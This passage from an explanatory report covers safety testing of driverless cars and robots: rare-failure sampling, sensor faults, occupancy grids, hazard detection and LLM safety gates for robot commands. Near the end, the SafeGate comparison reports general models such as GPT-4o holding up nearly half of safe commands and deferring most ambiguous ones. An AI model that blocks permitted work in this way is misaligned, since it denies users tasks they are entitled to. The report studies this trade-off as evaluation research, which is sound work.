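Real proposals do worse, often because they miss a type of failure. Suppose low sun also sends the car into the lane, again with a probability of one in a million. A proposal that concentrates on rain might produce this failure only once in 10 million runs. The 900 runs would almost certainly not include it, so the estimate would be half the true figure. If one run did include it, that run's weight would be 10, and the estimate would jump to more than one in 100.

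Delecki and colleagues found such an underestimate in a simulation of a controller trying to keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum can fall to either side, but one established method learned to push it only one way. The method's estimates averaged 54 percent too low and varied little between trials, so repeating the test would have given an engineer false confidence in the result.

Long runs are difficult because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its disturbances. If each of 200 disturbances is 10 percent more likely in traffic than under the proposal, the run's weight is 1.1 to the power of 200, or about 190 million, so a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

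Delecki and colleagues reduce these problems by making the proposal depend on the current state. For example, the proposal pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. They tested the method on the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, and two aircraft safety systems, with failure probabilities of about two to seven in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per trial, the method's average error was 9 percent in the pedestrian example, compared with 28 percent for plain sampling. Across all four systems, its errors ranged from 6 to 18 percent.

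These methods also depend on *p*(*x*) being right. If it does not account for, for example, heavy rain making work lights fail more often, more simulated runs will not correct the estimate.

### Training the surrounding traffic

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan described in *Nature* a way to learn a good proposal distribution for traffic. The vehicles around the test car usually behave normally, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Importance weights then correct the estimated crash rate for these extra dangerous moves.

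Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because so few moments lead to a crash. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, trains only on the critical moments. Mcity, the university's test centre, says this leaves out the long periods in which everybody behaves as expected. In one experiment, the researchers removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. They found that training the network on data from its own changing behaviour made the estimated crash rate too low, so they collected the data with a fixed pattern of behaviour.

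On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in 6 million runs in normal traffic and once in about 300 runs in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million runs with plain sampling and about 91,000 with the new method, or roughly 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, so the saving would have been nearly ten times larger if the weights had been equal.

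The team then drove a real car on two test tracks and added computer-generated vehicles to what its software detected, so crashes with those vehicles injured nobody. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. The researchers calculated that with ordinary traffic, this would have required more than 20 million runs on each track.

The method gives the same answer as a simulation of normal traffic, only faster, so it shares any error in that simulation. Simulated results may also not hold on real roads, which is a separate problem. The experiments varied only the roads and the vehicles on them. For example, a neighbouring car could cut in as the test car approached traffic cones, but the method would have to be extended to search for a dangerous arrangement of cones.

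### Generated test worlds

Engineers can also vary the cones, light and weather with a video generator called a world model. This is a neural network that generates what the car's cameras would record next, given the preceding images and the car's planned movement. The driving software responds to the new images, and the cycle repeats. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains that without this closed loop, when engineers only compare the car's decisions with an old recording, they cannot see how small errors build up. A car that steers slightly too late at the first cone, for example, will be in the wrong place at the second, and the recording does not show the view from there. *ZYT-World* also requires engineers to be able to edit the roads, vehicles and traffic lights to create rare scenarios.

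Companies are already using such systems. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) connects one to a driving model and a simulator, and can generate rare weather and unpredictable pedestrians. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) generates up to 45 seconds of video from seven cameras, and Xiaomi uses it to test its driving software. At 65 mph, 45 seconds covers about 1.3 kilometres of road, which is enough for the approach to a lane closure.

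*OpenLongTail* (2026) generates rare scenes for training driving models and tests the models in simulation, including in work zones. Two versions trained with additional rare scenes had no collisions in work zones, but collided in 12.5 percent of runs at complex intersections and 5.6 percent of runs overall. Those percentages are consistent with one collision in 18 runs, so the work-zone result may be based on very few tests.

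A world generator steered towards danger may keep producing a narrow set of unusual cases, a problem it shares with importance sampling. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns of this and adds that researchers still lack standard ways to measure how well generated scenes cover rare events and how plausible they are. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches directly for dangerous movements by the vehicles around the car, and penalises those movements more the further they depart from normal traffic. The penalty discourages implausible crashes, but a strong one could also hide an unusual hazard, such as a driver reversing out of a closed lane.

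Developers can use generated scenes to discover failures, but they need data from real roads to estimate how likely those failures are. A realistic video of a fallen cone, for example, does not show how often cones fall.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists several systems that evaluate robots' learned controllers, called policies, in generated worlds, including one for humanoids. It also lists a benchmark showing that good visual quality does not ensure success at a task. A generated café might look convincing even though cups pass through the robot's fingers, and a policy tested there could seem safer than it is.

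Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling can in principle search for failures in a robot's policy too, since they need only a simulator and control over its chance events. For a robot waiter, the search could vary a child's path, the position of a cup and a wet patch on the floor until the simulated arm hits the child. Mcity quotes Feng as expecting dense learning to help validate medical robots. Estimating *p*(*x*) is again difficult, because developers have extensive recordings of how people drive but far fewer of how toddlers move around a robot carrying hot drinks.

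## Mapping space and terrain to find physical hazards

Developers cannot simulate every lane closure that a driverless car will meet. When the car meets one they did not simulate, it has to detect the danger itself, using a model of the surrounding space that it builds as it drives. The model records which areas are solid, which are clear and, ideally, which the sensors have not yet observed. Engineers can study much of this before release because the sensors' limits and the calculations that build the model are largely the same on every road.

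### What the sensors measure and where they fail

A camera records the brightness and colour of light. A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes, so a pulse that comes back after 567 nanoseconds has hit something 85 metres away. A radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching.

| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fine detail and colour, enough to read a sign | Darkness, glare, fog and drops on the lens; it gives distance only by calculation |
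| Lidar | Accurate distances and shapes, by day or night | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on its window, and surfaces that absorb the beam or reflect it away |
| Radar | Distance and speed in darkness and most weather | Coarse outlines, and stray reflections that look like extra objects |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues most of these weaknesses, and *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes the coarseness of radar. Fog can severely impair lidar. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes chamber tests of four lidars, using a target that reflected 90 percent of the light. When visibility fell below 40 metres, the lidars could detect the target only at distances well under 25 metres. A worker in dark clothing would be even harder to detect.

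Mirror-like surfaces cause lidar errors in clear weather too. A polished tanker may reflect the beam away from the sensor, so the tanker is missing from the data. The beam may also bounce off the tanker onto another object and return late. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) explains that the lidar can then record a false point behind the shiny surface.

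Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's own software, and combinations of these. They released 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. A developer could apply them to recordings of lane closures to find out when the cones disappear. The paper shows what the damaged data look like, but does not measure how much worse a car would drive with them.

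Sensors need particularly careful calibration on a freeway because a small error in angle misplaces distant objects more than near ones. A sensor that points one degree off course misplaces an object by 17 centimetres at 10 metres and by 1.5 metres at 85 metres. The larger error is about 40 percent of the width of an American freeway lane, so a cone on the lane's edge could appear well inside it.

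### Combining readings in an occupancy grid

An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. Roboticists have used such grids since the 1980s.

Let *m* mean that a cell is occupied, *z* the newest reading and *Z* all the earlier ones. Bayes' rule gives

P(*m* | *z*, *Z*) = P(*z* | *m*, *Z*) × P(*m* | *Z*) ÷ P(*z* | *Z*).

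An equation of the same form gives the probability that the cell is empty. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(*z* | *Z*), which is hard to calculate, and leaves the odds:

odds(*m* | *z*, *Z*) = [P(*z* | *m*, *Z*) ÷ P(*z* | not *m*, *Z*)] × odds(*m* | *Z*).

Engineers then assume that, for a cell in a given state, the earlier readings carry no information about the new one. *Z* drops out of the bracket, and a second use of Bayes' rule turns the bracket into odds(*m* | *z*) ÷ odds(*m*). Here odds(*m*) is the prior, meaning the odds before any reading. Taking logarithms replaces the multiplication with addition:

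new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the reading − log-odds of the prior.

If the prior probability that a cell contains a cone is 0.5, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. A lidar echo from the cell gives a probability of 0.7 on its own, so its odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and its log-odds are 0.85. Each further echo adds another 0.85 to the cell's log-odds.

| Echoes from the cell | Log-odds | Probability that the cell is occupied |
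|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.93 |

If the next pulse passes through the cell, that is evidence that the cell is empty. A reading of 0.3 subtracts 0.85 from the log-odds and brings the probability back to 0.84. *OHM* (2022) points out that log-odds also avoid numerical problems when a probability gets very close to zero or one.

### When readings share an error

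Three readings justify a probability of 0.93 only if their errors are independent. If a camera mistakes a glint on wet asphalt for a cone, the second and third images contain the same glint, so they add almost no information and the probability should stay near 0.7. But a camera that takes 30 images a second captures ten in a third of a second, and from those the formula gives 0.9998. Missing a real cone is more dangerous. If spray hides one in ten successive images, and each counts as a reading of 0.3, the calculated probability that the cell is occupied falls to 0.0002.

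Agha-mohammadi, Heiden and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-rich grid mapping*, call the independence assumption incorrect. They point out that one cell cannot determine what a sensor will measure, because a wall may stand in front of it. They also object to storing only a probability for each cell. A value of 0.5 may mean that no sensor has observed the cell or that many readings conflict, and a planner should treat those cases differently. Their method accounts for all the cells along a line of sight and stores a measure of confidence with each estimate. It reduced map error by up to 30 percent, and its stated confidence matched the actual error far better than the standard method's did.

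The standard grid still works well with a good lidar. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) attributes this to the number of accurate readings, which soon outweigh the faulty assumption. With sonar, the same technique left walls out of the map because some of the sound bounced away from the sensor and the software treated the missing echo as free space.

### Still water

Standing water can cause the same error in a car's map. Rankin, Matthies and Huertas note in *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation* that lasers often get no return from it. If the software counts a missing return as free space, the map shows a flooded dip as empty road. Marking those cells as unknown is safer, but a car that stopped for every such cell might stop often, because other dark or shiny surfaces also return little light.

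Cameras have difficulty detecting calm water because it is smooth and evenly coloured, much like flat road, unless it reflects the sky or nearby trees. A pair of cameras can estimate distance by comparing two views, but they place a tree's reflection below the ground and about as far away as the tree itself, which leaves a hole in the map where the water is. Rankin and colleagues detected water by looking for these points below ground level, as well as for sky colours and smooth texture, and then moved the misplaced points up to the water's surface. The corrected map shows where the water is but not how deep it is, and a car needs both.

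More recent methods still do poorly on roads they have not been trained on. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) recorded flooded roads at five sites around Brisbane and tested five image models on them. Their score is the area both the model and the human labels mark as water, divided by the area either one marks. One model scored 87 percent at the site that supplied its training images, but between 7 and 31 percent at the other four. No model scored above 43 percent at those four sites. The models tended to miss water until the car was close, when it may be too late to stop. They also mistook shadows and uneven surfaces for water, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Flooded roads have already led to a recall of driverless cars.

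### From a map to a hazard

Whether a bump or a hole is a hazard depends on the machine. For rough ground, engineers commonly use slope, step height and roughness. Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, calculate the first two for a four-legged robot. Their software fits a plane to the ground around each cell. If the plane rises by *a* metres per metre in one direction and *b* in the direction at right angles to it, then

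slope = arctan √(*a*² + *b*²).

A hillside that rises 10 centimetres per metre to the north and 5 to the east has a slope of 6.4 degrees. To find steps, the software subtracts the plane of the hillside from the measured heights, so the robot can climb a steady slope and still avoid a kerb. On this hillside, a point 20 centimetres to the north should be 2 centimetres higher. If it is 14 centimetres higher, the remaining 12 centimetres are due to a step, and the angle of the step is arctan(12 ÷ 20), or 31 degrees.

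Roughness is the typical distance between the measured heights and the plane fitted to them. Loose rubble may be level on average and have no tall steps, yet its height may vary by several centimetres from one footfall to the next. Engineers set the limits for each machine, since a legged robot can step over a kerb that would stop a small delivery robot. Height measurements alone may not distinguish tall grass from a rock, because the two can have the same profile.

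For a car on a freeway, the main question is whether it can stop in time. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*,

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*.

A car travelling at 65 miles an hour, or 29 metres per second, covers 14.5 metres during a half-second delay and another 70 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. It must therefore recognise the closure about 85 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would reduce this distance to 75 metres, while a slippery road that limited braking to 3 would increase it to 155.

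If the software waits for three lidar scans and the lidar makes ten a second, the car travels nearly 6 metres between the first scan and the third. The first echo from a cone must therefore come from that much farther away, at about 91 metres.

The sensor also needs a fine enough resolution. The lidar on Malone and colleagues' research car has beams 0.7 degrees apart vertically and takes a reading every 0.35 degrees horizontally. At 85 metres, the gaps between readings are about a metre high and half a metre wide, so a cone 70 centimetres tall could stand in one without any beam hitting it. A car with that lidar would have to rely on its cameras to detect the cones, or drive more slowly.

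The same equation gives the maximum safe speed for a known viewing distance. A car that can detect obstacles 25 metres ahead and brakes as above can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 33 miles an hour. The lidars in the fog tests had a range of less than 25 metres, so a car relying on them would have to go slower still. A developer can write such limits into the ODD before release.

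Besides having enough distance to stop, the car has to recognise what it should stop for. An accurate occupancy grid shows the gaps between cones 20 metres apart as free space, so the software also has to join the cones into a line, as in the STPA example.

### Hazards mapped in advance and on arrival

A car can get information about a closure from a map prepared beforehand or from its own sensors. Planetary landers have used both approaches.

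NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater on Mars on 18 February 2021 with a hazard map already in its computer. *Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation HiRISE Orthorectified Image Mosaic* (Fergason, Galuszka and colleagues, 2020) supplied the images and ground heights from an orbiting spacecraft. Before launch, the mission team used orbital images to identify or infer the positions of cliffs, dunes and rocks.

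The lander then had to work out where it was on the map. *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the system, describes how a camera took pictures of the ground from a height of about 4 kilometres and the computer matched patterns of light and dark with the stored map. The computer needed five matches in each of three pictures before it moved on to smaller patterns, where it looked for at least 20 matches per picture. Johnson's *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (2021) reports that the design could normally reduce an initial position error of 3.2 kilometres to 40 metres within ten seconds.

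A second program chose a safe landing target within the area the lander could still reach, as *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction* (Dutta, Way and colleagues, 2021) describes. The program could move the landing point by up to 600 metres. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rover landed 5 metres from its target, against a permitted error of 60 metres.

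Before the landing, the team put the chance of success at about 85 percent without the system and 99 percent with it. One landing can't confirm those figures, since the lander would probably have survived without the system. The precision of the touchdown is better evidence, as are 17 helicopter flights over American deserts in which the team rehearsed the equivalent of 659 landings. Johnson also lists the conditions the system was designed for, such as a sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon. The sun's height matters because shadows change the patterns that the computer has to match.

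Mars Daily reports that even orbital maps with a resolution of one metre per pixel cannot fully capture small craters and large rocks. A lander can find them by scanning the ground as it descends, and JPL has tested lidar for this purpose on a rocket sled. In December 2013, China's Chang'e 3 hovered about 100 metres above the Moon, scanned the surface with a laser and moved to a clear spot to land. Tianwen-1 landed on Mars in a similar way in May 2021, as did Chang'e 6 on the far side of the Moon in June 2024. India's Chandrayaan-3 used cameras to look for hazards before its landing in August 2023. In March 2025, Blue Ghost, built by the American company Firefly, steered away from hazards twice before landing upright on the Moon.

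Four days later, Intuitive Machines' Athena ended up on its side in a lunar crater. The company partly blamed noisy readings from the laser altimeter and the long shadows near the Moon's south pole. A lander that misjudges its height may have no time to use what its cameras show. Even when everything works, hovering burns fuel, so the lander can search only a small area for a few seconds. An orbital map covers the whole crater, and people can spend months checking it.

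Most driverless cars combine a prepared map with live sensing so that they can avoid announced closures and detect unlisted ones. The map should be able to add hazards to those the sensors detect, but never remove any.

### Learned three-dimensional models

A flat grid handles overhanging objects badly. An excavator's arm may reach over an open lane at windscreen height while the road beneath it is clear. A three-dimensional grid of small cubes, called voxels, can represent the arm, but a single lidar scan leaves most of the cubes empty. Since about 2022, many researchers and companies, including Tesla, have trained neural networks to fill in the whole grid from camera images. A common method is to drive with a lidar, merge many scans into a dense model of the scene, and train the network to reproduce that model from the camera images.

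The network can mark space as occupied without identifying the object in it, so a car can avoid a mattress or an overturned trailer even if its software has no category for either. The network also estimates what lies behind a parked truck. This is useful for planning, but the estimate is a guess based on similar scenes and could miss a worker standing there.

Resolution and range are harder. Occ3D-nuScenes, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has voxels 40 centimetres wide, so a traffic cone fills only a voxel or two. Its grid extends 40 metres from the car in each direction, less than half the distance the car needs to stop at 65 miles an hour. Extending the grid to 100 metres with 10-centimetre voxels would increase the number of voxels 400-fold, from 640,000 to 256 million. An average score over so many voxels would hardly change if a network missed every cone in a closure, so developers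 need to score small obstacles separately.

A network trained on lidar labels can also inherit the lidar's blind spots. Malone and colleagues chose not to label their lidar data directly because the beams returned so few points from water. A network trained on such data without correction might learn to leave out the flood. Its probabilities also need checking, since they do not come from the log-odds formula. About 93 in 100 of the voxels that a network rates at 0.93 should be occupied, and engineers can test this on recorded drives before release.

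### Inspecting for hazards and choosing a route

The systems described so far map whatever is in view. SAFARI, built by Kafkasyali and colleagues at ETH Zürich, uses gaps in the map to decide where a robot should go next. The robot searches an area for objects that could be dangerous or important, and has to get close enough to detect them without running into anything.

SAFARI uses a variant of the occupancy grid, because ordinary cell probabilities give awkward results for a whole route. If a route crosses 100 cells and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being occupied, the chance of hitting something is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Splitting each cell in two, and leaving the figure at 1 percent, raises it to 87 percent although the ground is the same. SAFARI instead stores λ, the expected number of collisions per square metre:

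P(collision) = 1 − exp(−λ × area the machine sweeps).

A car two metres wide that drives 85 metres sweeps 170 square metres. With a λ of 0.001, the chance of a collision is about 16 percent, whatever the size of the cells.

A second layer of the map holds evidence about the objects. When the camera detects an object, the software adds positive evidence to the cells it occupies. When a cell is in view and the camera detects nothing there, the software adds negative evidence, but only if an object of a chosen size would have appeared large enough in the image to be detected. For an object with a radius of 20 centimetres, an empty view counts fully up to 3.6 metres, then progressively less, and not at all beyond 8 metres. The robot can thus distinguish ground it has inspected from ground it has only seen from too far away. The software also caps the total evidence for each cell, so that many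 similar views from one spot do not give it too high a certainty.

The planner sends the robot to the edge of the inspected area, where another look should reduce the uncertainty most, though it can also consider distance when choosing the destination. On the way, it scores possible paths by how much information the camera would gather, how far the robot would walk and how likely it would be to hit an obstacle.

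Kafkasyali and colleagues sent a robot on 11 missions at three outdoor sites: a road with litter beside it, a row of storage tanks and a partly collapsed building. On average the robot covered 98.7 percent of the ground it could reach, and it worked without human intervention 97.6 percent of the time. In the three missions with standard settings, it found 14 of 17 objects. It twice mistook rubble for a person.

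The size setting made a large difference on the road, where the team had placed eight objects:

| Radius of object assumed | Objects found | Mission time | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 metres | 8 of 8 | 744 seconds | 99.9% |
| 1.2 metres | 4 of 8 | 570 seconds | 99.9% |

With the larger setting, the robot counted distant views as proper inspections. It finished sooner but missed half the objects. It still reported the same coverage, because coverage measured only how much ground met the system's own standard for inspection. The comparison used one run at each setting, but the missed objects were small, as one would expect from distant views.

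Even at the smaller setting, the detector never found the orange number plates in more than about 25 percent of images at any distance, compared with a peak of 52 percent for bottles. The plates are larger than the bottles, so size cannot explain the difference. Kafkasyali and colleagues suggest that background, lighting and training data may all have contributed. They want a detector that comes with a measured miss rate, so that the software can account for the chance that an image with no detections still contains an object.

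The missions took place on plots of at most 320 square metres, at an average speed of 0.43 metres per second. The map updated twice a second, which is ample for a walking robot, but a car at 65 miles an hour would travel 14.5 metres between updates. The paper's route score counts collisions with physical obstacles, but keeping away from a detected object is an optional addition. The trials are therefore better evidence about where a robot should look than about how well it avoids dangerous objects.

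An autonomous car on a freeway needs a distance setting, similar to the size setting, that determines how close the car must be before an image without cones counts as evidence that the lane is open. If engineers chose that distance for detecting stalled trucks, the car could mark a lane as clear from 150 metres away, where a cone would be only a few pixels high in its images.

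## Recognising unfamiliar and context-dependent hazards

A robot moves in much the same way whether it hands someone a knife blade-first or handle-first, and an occupancy grid looks almost the same in both cases. The grid also shows the gap between two traffic cones as free space, even if the cones are there to close it off. Engineers can write a rule for each of these hazards once they have thought of it. But many roboticists argue that no set of rules will cover every kitchen or road, so the machine must recognise hazards that nobody listed. It can check whether a scene is unlike its training data, or use a model with broad general knowledge to work out what might go wrong.

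### Hazards that depend on context

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups. Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as the robot's physical state. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with people's values even though the user meant no harm. Adversarial actors misuse the robot or attack it, for example by editing a warning sign out of its camera images.

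Contextual hazards range from physical to semantic. Engineers can define a physical hazard by positions, speeds and forces, and can use control theory to get strong guarantees that a robot will avoid it. A semantic hazard depends on what things are and how people use them. Sinha and colleagues place hazards along this range by how much context is needed to judge them and how long the harm takes to occur. The table applies both measures to two of their examples, a simple collision and the closed lane.

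| Situation | What the machine must know besides the geometry | When the harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| An arm swings towards a person | Almost nothing | At once |
| A car heads between two cones | A line of cones closes a lane | Within seconds |
| A robot gives a one-year-old an uncut blueberry | The child will eat it and may choke | Within minutes |
| A robot leaves a blanket on a space heater | The heater will get hot | Perhaps hours later |

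The delay matters because a robot that reacts only to immediate physical danger may have left the room before the blanket catches fire. Software alone also can't detect some hazards. For example, a robot with no sense of smell can't tell that milk has gone off.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike a model's training data. A detector scores how unusual each scene is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. One kind of score measures how far the network's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images. Another measures how much the outputs of several trained networks differ for the same image.

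Engineers can set the threshold with conformal prediction, which Sinha and colleagues favour because it assumes little about the data and works on top of a large model. If engineers score 999 ordinary scenes left out of training and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, a new scene of the same kind has at most a 1 percent chance of causing an alarm. The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed hazards, because engineers have no sample of the hazards they failed to foresee. It also no longer holds when ordinary scenes change, as with the first snow of winter.

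Even a good detector is usually wrong when hazards are rare. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is hazardous, so a million scenes include 100 hazardous ones. A detector that catches 95 percent of them, and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others, gives 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in 106 is correct. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, as these invented figures show:

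| Threshold | Hazards caught | False alarm rate | Hazards missed per million scenes | False alarms per million scenes | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| High | 75% | 0.1% | 25 | 1,000 | 1 in 14 |

At the medium setting, a car that assessed a scene every ten seconds would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If it stopped each time, it would often block a fast lane. If it called a member of staff instead, a fleet of 1,000 cars would make about one call a second. Slowing down a little is much less disruptive, so it makes sense to respond mildly to a first alarm and look again. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors had to confirm each alarm, nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be correct. This would also roughly double the misses, and the errors are unlikely to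 be independent if both detectors use the same camera in the same glare.

Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, so a carnival float may get a very high score while parked safely. Familiar scenes can also be dangerous, since a car trained on thousands of pictures of cones may give the closed lane a low score and still fail to recognise that it is closed. Sinha and colleagues accept that uncertainty alone will not reveal every danger, and that too many requests for help can overwhelm human operators.

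Large models make it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar, because developers often build a robot's software on a model trained on much of the internet and can rarely inspect that data. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean to be out-of-distribution "for the internet", and they consider it computationally infeasible to train several such models and compare them. However, robots have far less experience of acting. Google DeepMind (2026) lists poor generalisation to out-of-distribution tasks as a known limitation of its on-robot model. A robot may therefore recognise a pan of hot oil in a picture without having learned to carry one.

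### Naming a hazard and choosing a response

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It has learned from a vast range of pictures and writing, so it may identify a space heater as something that gets hot even though no roboticist wrote a rule about heaters.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a patrol system built on this idea. One model writes a caption for the camera image, and another program produces a heatmap of the areas that stand out. A language model reads the caption and a summary of the heatmap, then classifies the scene as hazardous, a conflict or clear. Software chooses a response by looking for keywords in the caption. A firearm triggers a siren and a notification, a spill makes the robot report it and go around, and an obstruction makes the robot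 plan a new route.

The system still depends on a keyword list at the last step, so a hazard that matches no keyword gets no special response. The language model also never receives the image. In the freeway example, a caption such as "traffic cones on a road" would leave out the crucial fact that the cones form a line across the lane.

In the main test, the researchers placed large printed pictures along the robot's route, and the system responded correctly in 114 of 125 trials, or 91.2 percent. These pictures filled most of the camera's view, so they were easier to detect than a real spill across a room. On a separate set of 196 images, accuracy was 82.1 percent. The system missed 15 of the 97 hazards and raised false alarms on 20 of the 99 harmless images. At these error rates, if one scene in 10,000 were hazardous, about one in 2,400 alarms would be correct. Nearly three-quarters of the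 30 people surveyed said that the detection helped them feel safer, which could be a problem if they then watched the robot less carefully.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test more directly what models know about physical danger. The first version, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, responded to a change in robotics, as developers were giving vision-language models control of robots that could touch people. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe ASIMOV-2.0. They turned American hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Another 164 images test whether a model obeys a limit of the robot's body, such as a maximum weight it can lift. The results are for models of September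 2025:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the best models |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that satisfy a physical limit | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

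Models have improved since then, so the pattern of results is more useful than the exact figures. The models did best with written descriptions and worse with video, actions and the limits of a particular robot. At least part of this weakness was easy to correct. When Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more examples that worked through each object in turn, it broke the robot's limits less often than any leading model.

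In July, Parada (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest version of the benchmark, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests a model that supervises the model moving the robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervising model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, and trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It must also block tasks that the robot probably can't do, including out-of-distribution ones, and ask for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Parada's announcement gives no scores for these abilities. *ARC* (2026) objects that such a benchmark checks a model's behaviour under test conditions, but does not certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. For example, a model could pass the benchmark and then control an arm that is too strong to be safe in the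 ward where it works.

Recognising a hazard also gives no protection unless the robot acts on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 household test in which agents rejected only 5 to 10 percent of hazardous instructions, and a 2025 test in which even models with strong perception rejected almost none. The problem persisted when *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) changed the type of obstacle in a simulated home but kept the layout the same. Current robot controllers did not consistently leave more room or move more cautiously around the obstacles that required it.

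### Checks before a task starts

A robot that checks a command before it moves has time to think and can ask a question without leaving anybody in danger. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which examines each spoken or written command in this way. A language model considers the command alone, then adds the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for four kinds of hazard, which makes a matrix of 12 cells. One of the paper's sample commands is to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter. The matrix might then contain these entries, which are illustrative:

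| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Coffee can scald | A robot holding a hot drink may frighten people | The gripper may tilt a full cup | Somebody may knock the cup over later |
| **Environment** | Toys on the floor may trip the robot | The daughter may be in the bathroom | Her room may be up a flight of stairs | The only free surface may be a shelf above a cot |
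| **User** | She may be three years old | She may be afraid of robots | The user may have two daughters | She may be unable to move the cup to safety |

The language model has instructions to flag missing facts, such as the daughter's age, and not to assume that they are harmless. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that states how to prevent it. Ordinary code makes the decision:

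- It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented.
- It defers to a person if it does not know whether a severe hazard is preventable, if no template fits a hazard, if a critical fact is missing, or if the language model is unsure about a critical hazard.
- Otherwise it authorises the command.

Obi and colleagues used a benchmark of 230 commands to compare SafeGate with two general models instructed to make the same decision, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints.

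| System | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands authorised, of 83 | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 43 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 10 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate had the best balance. It had no failures in 100 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. It did worst on ambiguous commands, usually going ahead or refusing when it should have asked a question. GPT-4o asked much more often but also held up nearly half the safe commands, the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that comes with setting a threshold. In a simulated house, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks and RoboGuard authorised 28 of them, but the test included no safe tasks, so it could not measure false alarms.

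The choice of test matters a great deal. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) ran RoboGuard's own benchmark with a newer model, and RoboGuard let 10 percent of the attacks through. The paper's new method, RuleGraph, let none through and completed all 40 tasks in a separate set of safe instructions. In both comparisons, the people testing RoboGuard had built a competing system.

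SafeGate received a written description of each scene in the benchmark, so the result does not show whether a robot's cameras would have supplied the same facts. This gap is serious because many commands are dangerous only in certain situations. "Turn on the hob" is harmless unless somebody has left a plastic bowl on it. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests ordinary instructions of this kind. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) also includes tasks that cannot be finished safely, so the robot has to notice the hazard and leave the task undone.

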